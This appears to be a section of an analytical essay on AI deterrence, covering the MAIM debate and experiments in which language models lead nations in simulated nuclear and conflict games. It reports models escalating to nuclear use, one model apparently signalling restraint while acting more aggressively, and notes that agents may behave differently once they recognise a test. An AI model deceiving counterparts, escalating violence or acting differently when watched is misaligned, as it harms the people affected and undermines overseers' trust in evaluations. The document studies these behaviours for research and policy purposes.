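States that compete over AI would also have to estimate what would deter their rivals, although people rather than AI agents would make the decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, considered what would happen if a state came close to building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. Its rivals might expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. The paper argued that they would therefore sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would risk racing ahead. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

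In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM depends on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. The saboteur acts because a project looks dangerous, and the prospect can deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible. This changes the calculation, since successful sabotage takes away the prize. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded. If the chance of sabotage is s, its expected value is

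(1 − s) × 1,000 − 20

which stays positive until s passes 98 percent. A state that cares only about this average would go ahead even if it expected to fail 19 times out of 20.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly objected that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it has little more to lose by continuing. David Abecassis adds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers could restore a version saved before the damage. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. A state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter a determined rival, which would increase the risk of war.

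Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if a state keeps going. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it defied repeated warnings. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow states down, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that expecting sabotage would keep states from trying at all.

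States also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. Abecassis doubts this line is clear enough, since AI systems take over research gradually and a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

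The power grid is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may not have wanted to attack it or may have feared a conventional response. A vague threat also works best when a cautious rival can stay well clear of anything that might provoke retaliation. An attacker can easily leave a power grid alone, but an AI company can hardly stop improving its programming models without giving up much of its business.

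Even a clear red line would be hard to monitor. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said its efficiency had surprised them. American spies might also raise a false alarm if they saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistook it for a race to superintelligence.

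False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one large project in twenty is dangerous, and intelligence agencies correctly classify 90 percent of both dangerous and harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two out of three acts of sabotage based on these flags would hit harmless projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least adds warnings, talks and inspections. This is a good answer if states would attack each other's projects anyway. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, is less sure that they would. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect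 this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. They are one analyst's guesses, but they also imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American projects and the United States does not back down.

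MAIM also requires AI projects to remain easy to damage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage in other ways, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient so that it could withstand hostile action. Resilience lowers the value of attacking, but it also makes it harder for a rival to stop a project it fears.

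### Inspecting agents and counting capabilities

Developers can estimate what deters an AI agent by running it through a thousand simulated crises, which nobody could do with Brezhnev. They could vary the threatened loss and record when the agent stops attacking. They could also test whether it retaliates. If it retaliated in all of 300 independent trials, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would retaliate at least 99 percent of the time under the same conditions. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the ways agents might come to trust each other's commitments.

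However, an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently in a real conflict, and its owner can change its instructions in minutes, whereas a new missile silo takes months or years to build. Tests can also reveal that a threat is weak. Suppose an attack is worth 20 to the attacker and retaliation would mean a loss of 40. If the attacker learns that the chance of retaliation is only 20 percent, it expects to lose 8 and goes ahead. A rival with a copy of the agent could also search for the largest attack the agent would not retaliate against. Owners would therefore have good reasons to refuse a full inspection, and might accept only methods that let an inspector check one fact without seeing the rest.

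Counting AI capabilities is harder than counting silos. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside. They say no comparable measurement can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Abecassis would set limits earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which inspectors can at least find. Arnold's point about algorithms still applies, so a count of chips, like a count of missile launchers, would be fairly reliable but leave out much of what matters.

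Before deploying their agents, rivals could also agree on how the agents should behave. Clifton suggests they could build a single agent together, choose agents that work well with each other, or at least settle procedures for dangerous encounters. These could include a rule for setting a shared probability that a threat is real. Clifton proposes a formula that picks the probability that best fits the evidence both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' own reports would not work, because the target of a threat gains by reporting a lower probability than it believes.

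When the evidence fits several explanations equally well, such a formula can't identify the true one, and the rivals would have to choose a prior more or less arbitrarily. Even that choice could prevent the punishment in the earlier example. If both agents had known they would use 20 percent, the threatening agent would have expected a refusal and had no reason to bind itself, even if 20 percent was wrong.

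## What experiments with language models show

Researchers have begun to test some of these arguments by putting language models into simulated conflicts. A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on huge amounts of it. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. In a typical experiment, a program sends the model a description of a crisis, assigns it a country to lead and prompts it to choose what to do.

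The experiments below provide a good deal of evidence on escalation, or how far a model goes in using force, and some on arms-racing, in which rivals answer each other's weapons with more weapons. Rivals can also misjudge how much retaliation would deter each other, but none of the experiments measures that threshold directly.

### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what models expect of each other. Payne is a professor of strategy at King's College London (not the Keith Payne quoted earlier). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other had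 347 warheads and a much larger army.

In each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and their rival, and forecast the rival's next move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

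| Model | Average forecast error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The scale makes the averages hard to interpret. All the conventional options score between 3 and 100, so an error of about 85 points could mean expecting a formal protest and getting air strikes deep inside the country. Near the point where nuclear use begins, the same error is less than one step, because a limited nuclear strike scores 450 and the options on either side score 350 and 575.

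GPT-5.2's average error is also probably misleadingly low. Its game against itself supplied 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts, and in all 40 turns neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. If those 80 forecasts were off by 30 points on average (an invented figure), its average error against the other two models would be about 124 points.

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, and an agent with this bias might arm too lightly. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, which might lead an agent to arm too heavily. But these were forecasts of an opponent's next move, and a model could predict every attack correctly while still being wrong by a factor of four about how much retaliatory force would have prevented them.

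Payne found one error resembling the Cold War analysts' habit of assuming that Moscow reasoned as they did. Claude's mild actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its actions scoring between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 noticed the pattern, suggesting that Claude "cannot reliably control" its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately deceiving its rival, and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, did not consider this possibility. However, one quotation is weak evidence of a habit, and Payne invited this answer by asking each model to rate its rival's self-awareness.

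Some of the mismatches may not have been deliberate either. Payne added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling (125 points), there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. The model learned that this was an accident, but its rival did not. It happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. By a rough count from Payne's percentages, actions went at least 50 points beyond the signal about 106 times in the whole tournament, so accidents could explain up to four in ten of these cases. (Payne lists the raised move as the model's own action when he describes one game, so his tables probably do the same.)

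The accidents would also distort the forecast scores, because they only push moves upwards. If accidents added about 200 points on average, 46 of them in 658 moves would make even a perfect forecaster look 14 points too optimistic, which is a third of GPT-5.2's bias.

No model told its rival that a move had been an accident, although Payne's prompts suggested that it could. The rivals took the accidents for aggression. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. However, the rivals had little evidence that any particular move was an accident, since most moves were deliberate and no model disclosed its accidents.

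### When a deadline changed the rival

The most damaging forecasting failures came in games with a deadline. Twelve games had a deadline set by the scenario, and the side with more territory at that point won. Nine games had no such deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of the eight with a deadline.

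GPT-5.2's rivals kept predicting that it would act as it had before. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In a third, Gemini wrote that its rival's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

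These failures fit the earlier argument that an agent's record may not predict what it will do when a relationship is about to end. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because the two groups of games also gave the models different background stories. In one deadline scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

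### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Press reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, a figure that counts any game in which either side reached 450 points. In Payne's table for the separate models, Claude reached that level in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Even these rates overstate actual use, because they also count threats to destroy cities, which score 850 or 950, well above a limited nuclear strike. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that such moves made up at most 11 percent of any model's actions.

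The post mainly criticizes the accident rule. Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scoring 950 and 725, which accidents then escalated to all-out war. Payne explains this in his text, but his table still attributes all-out war to GPT-5.2 in 14 percent of its games, although the model never chose it. The critic is right that accidents that can only make things worse are a poor model of error. The rule does less damage to the finding about smaller nuclear strikes, because all three models also chose those deliberately.

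After a model chose an action of 450 points or more, its opponent de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases, or 14 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 31 percent. Payne gives 25 percent in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an article for King's College, but in the paper that is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats.

Payne counted how often nuclear use made a rival back down in a crisis that was already under way, which is usually harder than deterring an attack. The count can't quite show that nuclear threats rarely deterred, as Payne concludes, because when a threat does deter an attack, there is no attack to record.

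The scoring also gave the models little reason to back down. The model that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but no rule penalized the winner for dead citizens. Retaliation may have hurt the models so little that only losing the game could have deterred them. This could also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

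Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. The best-known writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials mostly express their doubts in private. The published text used to train a model would therefore contain a great deal about escalation and little about how to accept a defeat. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

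They also argue that such games produce data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a strong objection to using Payne's results to plan for a crisis between human leaders. It is much weaker when the question is how AI agents might misjudge each other, since that question is about how models behave.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game, which makes causes easier to identify. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a passive rival, second best if nobody attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the rival attacked.

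Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions. In each version, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games, with the same model controlling every player in a game. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but Chupilkin disclosed this limit to the players in only one version.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with a single attacker |
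|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Three players | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 |
| Two players, known length | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |
| Two players, with public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |

War broke out in every game of known length, as standard game theory predicts. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both expect an attack in the last period, they have no cooperation to protect in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking, so they may have judged their rivals correctly.

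The first two columns cast doubt on Chupilkin's explanation that messages helped through signalling and reciprocity. Players could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but the whole reduction in wars, from 51 to 33, came in the first. Games that got through that period nearly always stayed peaceful, with messages (46 of 47) or without them (28 of 29). The models seem to have responded to the prospect of exchanging messages, so the results are not evidence that anything they said changed a rival's decisions.

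In 25 of the 52 wars in the basic version, one copy of a model attacked while the other did nothing, even though mirror-imaging should work best between two copies of the same model. The prompt did not tell the players that they faced a copy. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so identical models can give different answers. Even a player that knew it faced a copy would have had to guess which answer the copy would give.

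Models also differed greatly. Sonnet never went to war in the basic version or the one with messages, while GPT-5 went to war in 96 percent of its games across all four versions. But Sonnet attacked in every game of known length. GPT-5.2's behavior changed similarly under Payne's deadlines.

Chupilkin's game tests fear and temptation better than it tests deterrence. The first attack ends the game, so the victim can never retaliate and no threat of retaliation can deter the attacker. The players also can't build weapons, so the game can't produce an arms race.

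### Arms-racing, and attempts to reduce escalation

The evidence on arms-racing is older and comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one of five models ran all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

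All five models escalated at first, and Fujimoto and Benz report that the rise was statistically significant, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The simulated countries also built up their forces in response to one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some later researchers attribute this arms-racing to every model, and others to only some of them. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, all now several generations out of date.

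An arms race among language models could have several causes. The models might overestimate each other's thresholds or the number of weapons an attack would destroy, as in the force-sizing model, or they might copy arms races described in their training data. The race alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so an experimenter would have to ask each model what force its country needed and why, then check its estimates against how the others behaved.

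In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment to test whether simple measures would reduce escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten simulations of the neutral scenario for each measure. They scored actions from −2 for peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

The first measure lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each of the others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

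| Measure | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Advice summarised from research on escalation | under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking rivals | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per simulation to zero. Escalation still rose over the 14 days under every intervention, and by the last day the two most effective had cut the escalation score by only about 40 percent.

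Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careful user can make a model much less belligerent, but not that the model judges its rivals any better. The experiment also could not measure whether a country achieved its aims. Every country received the calming instruction, but a government that used it could not count on its rival doing the same. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint led the other models to act more aggressively.

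Lower temperature helps partly by making a model more consistent, and inconsistency is itself a problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different real countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times with the possible answers in a new order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 percent for another Chinese model, GLM. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the questions.

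The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a reasonable judgement about North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training text. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish a fitting response from a biased one.

These experiments used single questions, with no opponent to respond. But if a model gives different answers to the same question, its deterrence threshold can't be a single number. A given threat might stop it from attacking in nine runs out of ten but not the tenth.

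### How well models read other minds

Some newer experiments test more closely whether a model can work out what another player believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were mostly simple programs that learned from earlier rounds, so the experimenters knew exactly what each opponent believed at every moment and how likely it was to choose each place.

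When GPT-5.4 had only the record of play, it picked the best move in about 67 percent of 54 decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the experimenters told it what the opponent believed, it picked the best move in 96 percent. Asking it to write down the opponent's belief before forecasting the next move did not reliably help. The model had trouble inferring the belief from behaviour, but used the belief well when given it.

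A defender who has to estimate a rival's threshold faces the same kind of task with much less evidence. The hide-and-seek players had up to 50 rounds and learned something from each one. If a rival has never attacked, the defender learns only that the existing threat, or something else, has been enough to prevent an attack. But real agents might know things about each other that these players did not, such as who had trained the rival and for what purpose.

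Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a different game and found more encouraging results. People in a room moved objects between containers while others came and went, and the model had to decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask for information or do neither. To do well, it had to keep track of who had seen what. Models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but recent ones matched the ten human players at tracking what others knew.

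No model could reliably detect when its own information was out of date unless it reasoned in writing first. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at every task. The weakness matters for mirror-imaging because an agent that overlooks gaps in its knowledge is likely to trust its picture of a rival too much. Agents making important decisions would presumably have time to reason in writing, so the weakness may matter mainly when they have to react very quickly.

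Ackerman's comparison of older and newer models is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Payne's error figures. Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, and the models in the other experiments have newer successors too. Newer models may well predict their rivals better, but they may also be harder to predict, since the models that reasoned in writing in Ackerman's game were better at lying to opponents.

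### Do the models understand the game?

A model can choose an action that looks sensible without having worked out its consequences. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using a game about companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices increased the chance that the winner would lose everything at the end.

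Researchers asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22.2 percent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 16.7 percent of the time. An agent that makes such mistakes could know exactly what its rival valued and still miscalculate deterrence, because the calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability.

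The result shows that one can't assume a model understands a game from how it plays. It doesn't show that the best models miscalculate, because the audit covered only Qwen. Pham and colleagues also had far more capable models play the race, including Claude Opus 5. Payne's models wrote fluently about credibility and resolve, but he did not report a comparable test of whether they could work out how territory and losses would change. Some of what looks like a strategic personality in his games might be a misunderstanding of the rules.

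The stronger models played very differently from each other. In races between two companies with no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 17 percent of the first five rounds and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83 percent. Human players averaged 56 percent, but individual people varied far more than repeated runs of any one model. An agent could therefore be badly wrong if it expected a rival built on another model to behave like itself or like a typical person.

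### What a direct test would need

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a Greenland crisis, comes closer to measuring what models value. It fits a set of preference weights to the choices of eight models, separately for each of six roles, with at least 1,613 observed choices behind every estimate. These weights could help predict which losses would most influence a model's choices in a given role. But they describe the model itself, and a misjudged threshold also involves what its rival believes.

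A direct test would add a second model, the defender, to the simulated crises described earlier, in which experimenters vary the threatened loss and record how often an agent attacks. The defender would observe the attacker and estimate how large a threatened loss is needed to deter it. Suppose the attacker attacks in half the runs when the threatened loss is 25 and in 5 percent when it is 60. If the highest acceptable risk of attack is 5 percent and the defender estimates 240, it has overestimated the threshold fourfold. If the models could also buy weapons, the same experiment could show whether this error starts an arms race.

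A defender testing a copy of its rival's model would have to give it the same instructions the rival would use in practice. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of their company's chief executive, which ranged over six levels from cautious to risk-seeking. The share of unsafe choices was between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points higher at the most risk-seeking level than at the most cautious, depending on the model. A defender could therefore measure the threshold of a perfect copy accurately and still be wrong about the rival, because the rival had given its own model a different description of whom it worked for.
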